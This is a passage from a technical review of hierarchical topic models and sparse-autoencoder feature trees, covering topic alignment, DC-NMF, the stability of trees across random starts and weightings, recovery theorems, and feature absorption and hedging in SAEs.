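Such a replacement is compatible with a tree, where child topics are meant to replace their parent. A tree also requires each new topic to come from a single old one, and only experiments can show whether this holds for LDA and NMF.

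### What alignment finds in simulated data

Fukuyama and colleagues tested topic alignment on 200 data sets simulated from LDA, so they knew the true topics. Each data set had 250 samples, 1,000 species and five topics. For each one, they fitted models with K from 2 to 10 and aligned the series with both product and transport weights. They also gave the software the true Dirichlet settings, which an analyst with real data wouldn't know.

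Up to K = 5, each new topic usually started a new path. At K = 5 and K = 6, nearly all the alignments had five paths. With larger models, product weights rarely gave more than five paths, but transport weights occasionally gave as many as eight at K = 9. The lowest coherence and refinement scores dropped abruptly once K exceeded 5, when the models began to include topics that resembled none of the true ones. In further simulations with 50 data sets at each sample size, the method picked the true number of topics more often with more samples.

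For comparison, they simulated ten data sets from a null model in which every sample has its own unrelated mix of species. The number of paths kept growing with K, coherence stayed near 0, and refinement stayed near 1, its value when all weights are equal. Alignment can therefore distinguish data with topics from data without any.

It is much less clear that alignment can distinguish a hierarchy from a list of unrelated topics. The five topics in the 200 data sets were independent random draws, so none was a subtopic of another. Yet refinement scores were also high below K = 5. A model with three topics has to merge some of the five, and each merged topic is then the parent of the topics it combines. Fukuyama and colleagues expect such compromises between true topics to score well.

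This weakens the argument that agreement between separate fits is evidence of a hierarchy. If sport, cookery and astronomy were three unrelated topics, a two-topic model might merge cookery with astronomy, and the alignment would show a neat branch. The branch would correctly show which topics the smaller model combined, but "cookery and astronomy" would not be a category in the documents. A hierarchy that LDA can recover therefore requires high refinement below the true K, but high refinement there is far from enough to show that such a hierarchy exists.

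### What a plateau shows

Real samples rarely follow LDA exactly, so Fukuyama and colleagues also added background variation. Each sample's expected composition was

α × (its mixture of the five topics) + (1 − α) × (a composition of its own).

The model is ordinary LDA at α = 1 and the null model at α = 0. At α = 0.6, two fifths of each sample's expected composition is unrelated to the shared topics. The simulations covered 21 values of α, with 50 data sets for each. The number of paths had no plateau at α = 0, but a plateau at five paths became steadily clearer as α increased. When α was small, all topics had nearly the same refinement score at every K.

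The more closely the data follow an LDA model, the better a plateau indicates the number of topics. Slow growth without a plateau suggests that the samples vary in ways that raising K won't capture.

As the six documents illustrate, a plateau does not show that the models nest, because a finer topic with two parents can start a new path as easily as one with a single parent. A plateau also does not show that the broad topics below it are meaningful. Only simulations support its position, which is not guaranteed.

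The diagram can mislead in a similar way. Fukuyama and colleagues note that an alignment can look like a tree between neighbouring sizes while the links to much larger models are scattered. If each document had exactly one topic, nesting between neighbouring sizes would guarantee nesting across all sizes, but alignment weights don't guarantee this because the method calculates them separately for each pair of models. The refinement score includes the distant links, so it can be low even when the diagram looks like a tree.

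### Detecting two versions of one community

One of the simulations includes something like a hierarchy. In some bacterial communities, two strains compete for the same role, so a sample contains only one of them. Fukuyama and colleagues simulated five communities, two of which had two versions that differed in 230 of the 1,000 species. Each sample had only one version of each community. The simulation therefore had five broad topics, or seven counting the versions separately.

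In the alignment presented in detail, the model with K = 5 did not distinguish the versions. One pair began to split at K = 6, and both pairs had split at K = 7. The links correctly traced each pair back to a single topic at K = 5. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts new samples, levelled off near K = 5, so an analyst who chose K by perplexity alone would have missed the two extra versions.

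Repeated simulations used 10 to 230 differing species, with 50 data sets for each of 12 settings. The more species differed, the better the fitted topics distinguished the versions, especially in models with more than five topics. This summary measures whether the models found the versions, not whether the alignment gave each pair the right parent. The evidence that the alignment can recover a true branching is therefore encouraging but rests largely on one worked case.

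### Vaginal bacteria from 135 people

Fukuyama and colleagues then aligned models of vaginal bacteria from 135 people sampled throughout pregnancy. In most people, one of four species of *Lactobacillus* dominates. Earlier clustering had produced five types, one for each of these species and a fifth for everything else.

The number of paths had a small plateau around K = 12 with both kinds of weights, more clearly with product weights. Fukuyama and colleagues take the plateau's small size as a sign that the data don't strictly follow LDA. Most topics near K = 12 were coherent, and topics with low refinement began to appear at K = 14, which suggests that larger models were overfitting. The researchers conclude that K = 12 gives the best summary, but two of its twelve topics had low coherence and may be spurious.

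They also suggest K = 7 for a broader view. Four of its topics are the familiar *Lactobacillus* types, and a fifth is a stable community of particular *Gardnerella* and *Atopobium* species. The remaining two have low coherence but high refinement, and they divide into narrower communities in larger models, as one would expect of branching points in a tree. Together, the three non-*Lactobacillus* topics describe the old "everything else" type in more detail. The pattern doesn't prove that there is a tree, because the simulations with unrelated topics show that a merger of two unrelated communities would have the same scores.

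The case for K = 7 is based partly on the median refinement score, which peaked there with product weights. But scores for models of different sizes aren't directly comparable, because the maximum score is K. Dividing each score by K might move the peak.

They also fitted hierarchical LDA to a subset of the same data. This model arranges topics in a strict tree and lets each sample use only the topics along one branch. But bacterial communities from different branches can live in the same person, so the model had to repeat similar topics in several branches to describe the mixtures. Forcing topics into a tree can therefore create duplicates. Fitting one hierarchical LDA model took just under a minute, compared with 20 to 25 seconds for fitting and aligning 15 ordinary LDA models.

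### Starting a flat model from the leaves of a tree

The alignment experiments start with flat models and look for a tree, whereas Du and colleagues turn a tree into a flat model. Their method, DC-NMF, splits the collection repeatedly by rank-two NMF until there are K leaves. It then takes one topic from each leaf as the starting table W, calculates every document's memberships in all K topics, and updates the topics once. The result is an ordinary flat NMF model, in which a document can again mix topics from distant branches.

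The step from leaves to mixtures can't make the fit worse. If Xᵢ contains the documents in leaf i and wᵢ is that leaf's topic, Du and colleagues prove that

min over H of ‖X − WH‖² ≤ Σᵢ (min over hᵢ of ‖Xᵢ − wᵢhᵢ‖²),

where all memberships are nonnegative. On the right, each document can use only its own leaf's topic. On the left, it can use them all, including the option of using only one. With documents 1 and 6 from the earlier example as the two topics, the right side is about 13.2 and the left side is 0.

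This doesn't show how close the result comes to the best flat model, which nobody can compute for a large collection. Du and colleagues instead compared DC-NMF with three standard flat NMF algorithms on the full RCV1 news archive, with 20, 40, 80 and 160 topics. DC-NMF and one of the three, HALS, reached the smallest errors, and DC-NMF's advantage grew with the number of topics. One full round of updating memberships and topics usually reduced the error considerably, and further rounds reduced it only slightly.

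Turning the leaves into a good flat model therefore seems to take little computing time. For 70 topics on the Cora papers, the tree alone took 2.4 minutes, DC-NMF took 2.6, and flat NMF from the usual start took 55.3. This also suggests that good flat models of different sizes can lie near a single tree. The leaves of one tree at two sizes nest by construction, so if each set is one round away from a competitive flat model, forcing a hierarchy may make the model only slightly worse on RCV1, even if the loss could be large in the worst case.

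However, the error drops considerably after one round, which shows that the leaves are not yet a good flat solution. DC-NMF's topics also matched the known classes better than the tree's did on all four labelled collections. Du and colleagues suggest that setting outliers aside while building the tree gives DC-NMF better starting topics, which may explain its advantage over ordinary flat methods. The tree sets aside the same documents, so this can't explain DC-NMF's advantage over the tree. Some of that advantage presumably comes from correcting early assignments that the tree had made permanent.

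Du and colleagues compare errors, running times and agreement with labels, but they don't compare the topics before and after the update. Two NMF models can have almost the same error and quite different topics, so a small difference in error doesn't guarantee that the tree's structure survived. A direct test would be to align the leaves with the updated topics, and then align the updated models of different sizes with one another. In a comparable test on SAEs, Leask and colleagues move features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the effect on reconstruction.

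## Does the tree depend on the order of splits, the weighting or the random start?

Two different trees may fit the same collection equally well. Which one we get then depends on the procedure, such as how it weights the words or where it starts. Four short documents are enough to show the problem.

### Four documents with two good trees

Suppose four news reports each contain one subject word, "football" or "election", and one country word, "UK" or "US", and every combination occurs once. Subject words have weight a in the table of counts and country words have weight b. The report on UK football has a in the row for "football", b in the row for "UK" and zeros elsewhere.

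Rank-two NMF can split this collection by subject. The football topic is then the average of the two football reports, with weight a on "football" and b/2 on each country word. Each report differs from its topic by b/2 on both country words, so the squared error is b²/2 per report and 2b² over all four. By the same reasoning, a split by country has a total error of 2a². The smaller of these totals equals the error of the singular value decomposition, which is the lowest any two-topic model can reach. The first split is therefore by subject if a is larger than b, and by country if b is larger.

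The second round of splits separates the two reports in each group, so the leaves are the same either way:

| First cut | Squared error after it | Second cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 2b² | UK football from US football, UK election from US election |
| Country | 2a² | UK football from UK election, US football from US election |

UK football is most closely related to US football in the first tree and to the UK election in the second. A test that treats the leaves as an unordered list, like the one Kuang and Park used, would give both trees the same score.

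The weights a and b are partly the analyst's choice. If every report names its country twice and its subject once, the raw counts give a = 1 and b = 2, and the first cut is by country. Tripling the counts of the subject words makes a = 3, and the first cut is then by subject. Analysts routinely reweight words, most often with tf-idf, which multiplies each count by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer documents. Kuang and Park list the ability to use tf-idf as an advantage of NMF over LDA, which can't use it. In the four reports, tf-idf wouldn't change the relative weights, because every word occurs in two of them. In a larger collection with two countries and dozens of subjects, it would increase the weight of the subject words relative to the country words.

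When a = b, the two cuts tie with each other and with two other solutions, so the random start determines the result. Each of the other solutions uses a pair of opposite reports as its topics, such as UK football and the US election, and assigns the remaining two reports half to each topic.

The random start still matters when the weights are close but unequal. If the topics are the two countries, the best memberships put each report wholly in its own country, and refitting the topics to those memberships gives the two countries again. With nearly equal weights, the split by country is therefore a local optimum even if the split by subject fits slightly better, and some starts end there. Keeping the best of several runs would solve that problem, but it would not break a tie between equal weights.

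With four topics, NMF has an exact solution whose topics are the four single words, which aren't the leaves of either tree. The UK football report, for example, is a times "football" plus b times "UK". This is arguably the best description of the collection, but it isn't a tree, because every report belongs to two topics. The four reports themselves are also an exact set of topics, so we can't use the error to choose between the two solutions.

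Topic alignment would give different refinement scores for these two solutions. With a = 2 and b = 1, the model with K = 2 cuts by subject. If the model with K = 4 finds the four reports, the football topic at K = 2 has a perfect refinement score of 2. If it finds the four words, "UK" and "US" each come half from football and half from election, and the football topic's score drops to 5/3.

### What early cuts, the leaf budget and the outlier rule fix

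In the country-first tree, no group contains just the two football reports, so football as a whole never appears as a category. Further splitting can't create that category, because the program never moves a document between branches. A reader would have to notice that two leaves in distant branches are about the same subject.

The maximum number of leaves also affects how readers interpret the tree. With a limit of three, the program can split only one of the first two groups. A subject-first tree might then end with UK football, US football and elections, which wrongly suggests that only football differs between countries. The two groups are equally divisible in this example, and a limit of four lets the program split both. In a large collection, the limit will nearly always leave some divisible groups unsplit, so an undivided leaf is weak evidence of a uniform subject.

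The outlier rule makes one branch depend on the others, because it compares a small child's score with those of all the current leaves. Suppose the program is splitting a sport group, and one child is tiny and scores 0.05. The program keeps the split if a leaf in the politics branch scores 0.04, but if every other leaf scores at least 0.10, it sets the tiny child's documents aside and tries again. The same sport documents can therefore be split differently depending on how the program had divided politics.

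Kuang and Park built trees from several random starts but reported only average scores, so their results don't show how much the trees differed.

### What the set of sizes changes in topic alignment

In topic alignment, each model is fitted independently, but the diagnostics depend on which model sizes the analyst chose. The refinement score is an average over all the larger models, so adding or omitting one changes a topic's score even though the topic itself is the same.

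Take the earlier reports on sport and politics from three countries, where the best two topics were the subjects and the best three were the countries. Suppose that K = 6 gives one topic for each pairing of subject and country, all equally common. The sport topic at K = 2 then has these scores:

| Sizes fitted | Refinement score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 6 | 2 |

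An analyst who skipped K = 3 would see a perfect tree.

Alignment paths can also depend on which values of K the analyst fits. Suppose the model with K = 2 has a politics topic and a sport topic, and the sport topic covers five documents about football and four about tennis. The model with K = 3 has separate topics for politics, football and tennis, and the one with K = 4 also divides football into three league reports and two cup reports. If the analyst fits all three models, sport joins the path of football, its largest descendant. If the analyst fits only K = 2 and K = 4, sport joins the path of tennis, which is then its largest descendant.

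The analyst can check these effects fairly easily by leaving out one size at a time and recalculating the diagnostics from the same fits. The random start is a more serious problem because it changes the fits.

### Rerunning topic models

*TopicCheck* (Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) compared 50 runs of a structural topic model on 13,250 political blog posts, with the same settings each time. This model is a relative of LDA that can use information about each document. A program then grouped topics from different runs by the similarity of their words, with at most one topic from each run in a group.

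Some topics were extremely stable. Barack Obama and John McCain each had a topic in all 50 runs, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had one in 49. Topics about the economy varied more. Half the runs found a broad topic, while the others found only one or two narrower topics, on taxes and on the financial crisis, and no run found all three.

This is a problem for anyone building a tree, because the random start decided whether the model returned the parent topic or its children at the same K. If a run at one K found the narrow topics and a run at a larger K found the broad one, an alignment would show topics merging as K grew. An analyst with only one fit at each K couldn't know that another start would have shown them splitting.

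Chuang and colleagues also varied which rare words they removed, which amounts to giving those words a weight of zero. They used 2,398 news reports about the rise of China and ten vocabularies, from 1,481 words down to 124, with six runs for each. A topic about the Beijing Olympics appeared consistently with the two largest vocabularies and disappeared with the other eight. With large vocabularies, Hong Kong appeared alongside Taiwan and Macau. With smaller ones, the topic shifted towards Hong Kong's own status as a special administrative region. A hierarchy built from the large-vocabulary topics might put Hong Kong under a regional heading that the small-vocabulary topics would give no reason to create.

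Stability depends heavily on the choice of model. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) compared LDA with four newer neural models in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*. They used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US Congress bills, with K = 25, 50, 100 and 200. They ran every model ten times for each dataset and K, then matched the topics between runs. To measure the distance between two topics, they compared the topics' ranked word lists, giving most weight to the top words. The distance is 0 if the lists have the same words in the same order and approaches 1 if they have no words in common.

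The average distance was 0.22 to 0.41 for LDA and 0.38 to 0.84 for the neural models. For LDA, it usually rose with K, for example from 0.22 at K = 25 to 0.37 at K = 200 on the Wikipedia articles with a 5,000-word vocabulary. The finer levels of an alignment are therefore probably less repeatable than the broad ones.

The ten runs also differed in their settings, so the random start can't explain all of this variation. But when Hoyle and colleagues fixed the settings and varied only the start, LDA's stability hardly changed. Much of its remaining variation probably comes from the start.

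They suggest running a model several times, clustering similar topics from all the runs and averaging each cluster. The averaged topics agreed with human categories better than the median single run did in 97% of their comparisons. An alignment could use such averages at each K, although averaging might blur together two good solutions, such as the two cuts of the four reports.

Flat models can be stable while the trees built from the same documents aren't. Miller and McCoy (2017), in *Topic Model Stability for Hierarchical Summarization*, tested this with a probabilistic model that learns a whole topic tree at once. They used abstracts from a computing journal, articles on global warming and abstracts from a general science journal, with four runs for each combination of settings. They combined the runs into a representative model, keeping the topics that at least two runs shared, and measured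 how many topics in the individual runs matched it:

| Structure | Share of topics that matched |
|---|---|
| Flat | 99–100% |
| Two levels below the root | 83–98% |
| Three levels below the root | 43–77% |

The models had similar numbers of topics within each comparison, so the drop isn't simply due to deeper trees having more topics. Part of it comes from the matching rule, under which two topics can match only if their parents do. One mismatch near the top prevents everything below it from matching. This is a reasonable way to compare trees, but some of the unmatched topics may have had good counterparts in another branch.

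Miller and McCoy then ran the three-level model 16 times on papers from a machine learning conference, under somewhat varied conditions. With a strict threshold for similarity, ten of the trees fell into groups of five, three and two, and the other six were too different to join any group. They conclude that two levels are stable enough for organising a summary, but three generally aren't.

### Rerunning sparse autoencoders

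An SAE starts from random weights, so a tree built from its features may also depend on the random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They matched features one to one between the two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

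Two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M from different random seeds, shared only 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear again with a different seed.

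The overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and researchers read a feature-splitting tree from smaller dictionaries to larger ones. Peng and colleagues found that most features of a small dictionary persisted in larger ones, so the extra features may account for most of the variation from seed to seed. If so, the upper levels of a tree would be fairly reproducible and the leaves much less so.

Allowing more features to be active might restore missing parents, but it also reduced the overlap. It may therefore make a tree more complete but less repeatable.

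Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later reported more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable, and the average feature reappeared in three quarters of the runs.

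These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, which come from larger dictionaries, other networks and a stricter test that includes the encoder. The design of the SAE matters a great deal as well:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several limits at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
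| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, which keeps only the largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the more reproducible autoencoder types reconstruct the activations less well. Paulo and Belrose had also found that TopK depended more on the seed than ReLU did. Longer training helps only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

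The unstable features were less important on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fired.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs covered much the same region of the activation space. They suggest that each SAE divides this region differently, and tested the idea with artificial data generated from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

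For a tree, this could mean that a family of narrow features reappears across seeds even when the individual features don't. Two runs with different seeds might both produce a branch for fragments of surnames, for example, but split it differently. Neither study compares parent–child links between seeds, so we don't know how often this happens.

Reproducibility at least distinguishes a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although a language model could still write high-scoring explanations of the features. They also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across seeds. After brief training, these explained nearly as much variance as the originals, so a researcher could start a tree from reproducible features without losing much reconstruction accuracy.

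### When repeated splitting recovers a true tree

Mathematicians have proved that repeated two-way splitting can find the right tree if one exists. The clearest results are for networks, where the task is to find communities of nodes with similar links.

*Hierarchical community detection by recursive partitioning* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the communities are the leaves of a balanced binary tree. The chance of a link between two nodes depends only on how far up the tree their branches meet. Usually, the chance is highest within a community and falls with each level up the tree. The algorithm calculates the eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of links. It separates the nodes with positive entries from the rest, then splits each group the same way until a stopping rule indicates that the group contains only one community.

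With four communities of m nodes each, let the chance of a link be 0.3 within a community, 0.2 between sister communities and 0.1 across the top split. Apart from a small correction because nodes don't link to themselves, the expected table has eigenvalues of 0.7m, 0.3m, 0.1m and 0.1m. The second corresponds to the top split and the last two to the lower splits, so the algorithm makes the top split first. If sisters also had a 0.1 chance of a link, all three splits would have an eigenvalue of 0.2m, and the eigenvalues wouldn't determine which came first. Li and colleagues note that the tree isn't unique when all communities are equally related.

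They prove that the algorithm recovers the whole tree exactly, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. The proof requires communities of equal size, clear differences between the link probabilities at successive levels, a reliable stopping rule and enough links. If the number of communities is fixed, the average number of links per node has to grow slightly faster than the square of the logarithm of the network's size. The conditions become harder to meet at each lower level, so the algorithm can get the upper levels right even when the lower ones cannot be recovered, which is an advantage over methods that look for all the communities at once.

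The four news reports violate the theorem's main assumption. If we measure how related two reports are by their inner product, the UK football report has a score of a² with the US football report, b² with the UK election report and 0 with the US election report. In a tree with subjects at the top, the UK football report would have to be equally related to both election reports. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, but a splitting program would still return a tree.

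*Community Detection through Recursive Partitioning in Bayesian Framework* (the 2025 paper) proves that repeated splitting can find the right leaves even in networks with no assumed hierarchy and an unknown number of communities. As with the four reports, correct leaves don't imply a correct order of splits.

The guarantee also fails for lower splits if the first cut misplaces even a small share of the nodes. *Consistency of Spectral Clustering on Hierarchical Stochastic Block Models* (2020) explains that a group containing a few nodes from the other branch no longer follows the assumed model, so the proof doesn't apply to the next split, though the lower splits may still turn out well.

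All these results are for nodes that each belong to one community, split by eigenvectors or similar criteria. They don't cover documents with mixed topics or splits by rank-two NMF.

### Recursive recovery of mixed topics

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies*, prove a result for documents that do mix topics. Their method, STROD, assumes that each word is generated by a random walk down a topic tree. At each branching point, the walk moves to one of the child topics, with probabilities specific to the document. The word is then drawn from the topic at the leaf where the walk ends. A parent's word distribution is therefore a weighted average of its children's, so STROD can find the parent before the children.

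To find the children of a topic, STROD counts how often pairs and triples of words occur in the same document. After a correction that depends on the Dirichlet settings, the two tables have the form

M₂ = Σ λ_z φ_z ⊗ φ_z

M₃ = Σ λ_z φ_z ⊗ φ_z ⊗ φ_z,

where φ_z is the word distribution of child z, λ_z is its share of the parent, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. Many different sets of topics would produce the same table of pairs. Adding the triples leaves only one set, as long as no child's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. The calculation still uses random starting points, but with exact tables they all lead to the same answer.

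STROD then divides the words between the children instead of the documents. Suppose sport and politics are equally common, and "tax" has probability 0.01 in sport and 0.09 in politics. A tenth of every occurrence of "tax" then goes to the sport branch and the rest to politics, so the report on taxes for a new stadium can contribute to both.

Wang and colleagues prove that STROD has two properties that rank-two splitting lacks. With enough data from the assumed model, it returns the true word distributions. And changing the number of subtopics under one topic doesn't affect anything outside that topic's branch. Extending a tree also doesn't change the topics already in it.

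The first guarantee holds only if the documents follow the model and the program has the right number of children and the right Dirichlet settings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, with real data, an error in a parent can pass to its children. The second guarantee covers changes the user makes further down the tree, so it doesn't protect against a poor first level.

They also object to solving for broad and narrow topics independently, because this neither reveals nor guarantees a relationship between the levels. Topic alignment measures that relationship afterwards but, by design, doesn't guarantee one.

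### Merging the parts of one large model

A third approach, from *Dendrogram of mixing measures* (Do, Do and colleagues, 2024), is to fit one model that is deliberately too large and then merge its most similar parts step by step. This avoids both a series of cuts and a series of fits. The method is for mixture models, in which each observation comes from a single component, as in clustering. Such models often need more components than people would recognise as categories. A standard criterion gave about 100 components for images of the ten handwritten digits, presumably because people write each digit in several styles.

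At each step the method merges the two components with the smallest value of

‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the components' parameters, such as their centres, and p₁ and p₂ are their shares of the data. The merged component has the combined share and the weighted average of the parameters. Two components with shares of 0.3 and 0.2 at a distance of 1 have a value of 0.12. Components with shares of 0.5 and 0.02 at a distance of 2 have a value of only 0.08, so the program merges them first. This clears away the tiny, stray components that an oversized model tends to produce.

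Do and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the levels of this tree converge to those of the tree built by merging the true components in the same way. The heights of merges between surplus components shrink towards zero, while those between true components stay positive, so the gap in heights shows where the true components begin. Merging also improves accuracy. With a hundred times as much data, the oversized model's error falls roughly threefold, while the error of the merged levels falls about tenfold.

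The theorem assumes that the data come from a mixture of the chosen kind, that its components are distinct enough to identify, and that the program finds the best-fitting oversized model. Under the last assumption, the tree doesn't depend on the random start, but in practice it still can, because the program may not find the best fit. The merging rule defines the "true" tree, so convergence to it doesn't show that the components are related in that way in the world.

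Suppose many reports cluster in equal numbers around each of the four combinations of subject and country. Two clusters that differ only in country have a squared distance of 2b², and two that differ only in subject have 2a². If a is larger, the program first merges the countries within each subject, which gives the subject-first tree; if b is larger, it gives the country-first tree. More data would make either tree more certain, but the choice between them would still depend on how the analyst weighted the words.

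## Does a finer feature refine its parent or take over part of it?

When several narrow features replace a broad one in a larger SAE, a token about football often activates only "football" and not "sport". This conflicts with the natural reading that the larger SAE has found finer distinctions within the same category, because the broad category should then survive and the token should activate both features.

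The strongest argument against reading such splits as a hierarchy is that dictionary size and sparsity can produce them while the network stays the same. Suppose a network represents sport and football by perpendicular unit vectors s and f. Of every 100 tokens, 10 are about football and have the activation vector s + f, 30 are about other sports and have the vector s, and 60 are unrelated to sport and have the zero vector. An SAE for this network can go wrong in different ways depending on whether it has one feature or two.

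### How a narrow feature absorbs a broad one

With two features, the SAE could learn s and f. Each football token would then activate both, for a total activation of 30 + 2 × 10 = 50. *A is for Absorption* proves that another solution has a lower total activation. In that solution, the football feature takes the direction s + f, and the sport feature stops firing on football tokens. Each football token then activates one feature instead of two, so the total falls to 40, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

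Training can reach this solution in small steps. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The sport feature's encoder becomes s − δf, and the football feature's direction becomes f + δs. On a football token, sport then has an activation of 1 − δ and football has an activation of 1, so the decoder returns

(1 − δ)s + (f + δs) = s + f.

The average activation per token is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

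where p₁₁ is the share of tokens with both parent and child, and p₁₀ is the share with the parent alone. In the example, it falls steadily from 0.5 at δ = 0 to 0.4 at δ = 1. Every increase in δ lowers the penalty, so training has no reason to stop before the parent is silent.

The proof allows the direction s + f to have a length greater than one. If all directions must have length one, the football feature has to fire at 1.41 and the total at full absorption is 44.1, which is still below 50. An SAE that limits the number of active features, whatever their strength, gains from absorption only at δ = 1, when the sport feature switches off completely.

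The network has a direction for sport, which it also uses for football, but it has no direction for "sport other than football". Yet when this SAE is compared with a smaller one whose single sport feature fires on all 40 sport tokens, that feature seems to have split into "football" and "sport other than football". The split looks ideal because the two children never fire together and neither fires outside the old sport feature.

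Absorption also affects the measures that researchers use to link features within one SAE. If the features are s (sport) and f (football), sport's activation coverage of football is 1, but the cosine between their directions is 0. After full absorption, the coverage is 0 and the cosine is 0.71, so each measure misses the relationship in one of the two cases.

On the other hand, absorption can be a sign of a hierarchy. *A is for Absorption* describes four-feature SAEs trained on artificial data with four true features. When these features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could fire only alongside another (the parent), the child absorbed the parent, and the two independent features were unaffected. A mismatch between a feature's encoder and decoder might therefore help researchers find real hierarchies. It wouldn't prove that a hierarchy is strict,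 because a weaker form of absorption remained when the child could occasionally fire without its parent. In that case, the parent fired at 0.67 alongside the child and at 1 on its own.

### The word "short" and the letter S

In the clearest example from a real network, an SAE with about 16,000 features was trained on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. One of its features fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had a separate feature. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activations, still classified "short" as beginning with S.

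The direction of the "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the cosine for the main S feature. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off impaired the network's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect. The narrow feature had evidently taken over the main S feature's role for this word.

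To see how common this is, the researchers looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's features for that letter. They counted a case as absorption if a single other feature clearly supplied the missing information. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and found it more often in larger and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features together supply the missing information.

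First letters are useful here because it is always clear whether a feature should fire. It is harder to say whether a sport feature should fire on an article about a footballer's divorce. First letters are still an odd kind of hierarchy, and few people would want a tree of them.

### Small dictionaries merge correlated features

Small SAEs have a different problem from the holes that large ones can leave in broad features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features tends to mix related features together. This is called hedging.

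Suppose the SAE for the 100 tokens has only one feature. If its direction is s, each football token leaves a squared error of 1, for a total of 10. Tilting the direction towards football, to s + 0.3f rescaled to length one, raises the error slightly on the other sport tokens but lowers it much more on the football tokens, so the total falls to about 7.0. The best single feature is therefore a blend of sport and football. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the tilted feature fires on the same 40 tokens as a pure sport feature.

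| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| When it occurs | Too few features for both concepts | Enough features for both |
| Cause | Reducing reconstruction error | Reducing activity |
| Effect on the broad feature | Its direction tilts towards the narrow one | It stops firing on the narrow cases |
| Relationship required | Any correlation | A hierarchy, or something close to one |
| Worst in | Small dictionaries | Large dictionaries |

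Hedging requires only that features be correlated, so it can suggest a parent-child link where none exists. If recipes and advertising often occur together, a small SAE may have a recipe feature with some advertising mixed in. When a larger SAE gives advertising its own feature, the two will look related, although advertising isn't a kind of recipe. In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, a high sparsity penalty could prevent this mixing for weakly correlated features, but not for features in a strict hierarchy.

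They measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, then training it further alongside a copy without the additions. If an old feature's direction had included part of a missing feature, it should lose that component once one of the new features represents the missing one. They subtracted the change they would expect along random directions. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, and still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Luo and colleagues' trees for the same network have 2,048 and 4,096 features on their top two levels, so there was probably a good deal of hedging in the independent SAEs they used for comparison.

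The same test can reveal a plausible parent. When Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an SAE that had 8,192, the new feature responded to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the largest component along the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. Since "rel" can also link other things, this looks like a real case of a narrow feature separating from a broader one.

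Hedging and absorption can together produce a branch in the example even though the network doesn't change. With one feature, the SAE learns a blend of sport and football, and with two, it learns one feature for football and another for sport without football. The branch correctly places football under sport, but it misrepresents both the parent and the other child.

### New features and replacements

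Even without these distortions, some features of a larger SAE may be unrelated to any feature of the smaller one. Leask and colleagues tested this with SAE stitching, which moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

If adding a feature to the smaller SAE lowers the error, the smaller SAE lacked some of its information, and Leask and colleagues call the feature novel. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had most of the information, which is now included twice. Such a feature can replace similar ones in the smaller SAE. There are too many combinations to test, so they instead classify a feature as novel if its highest decoder cosine with any feature in the smaller SAE is below a threshold. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, after looking at how well the cosine predicted the change in error.

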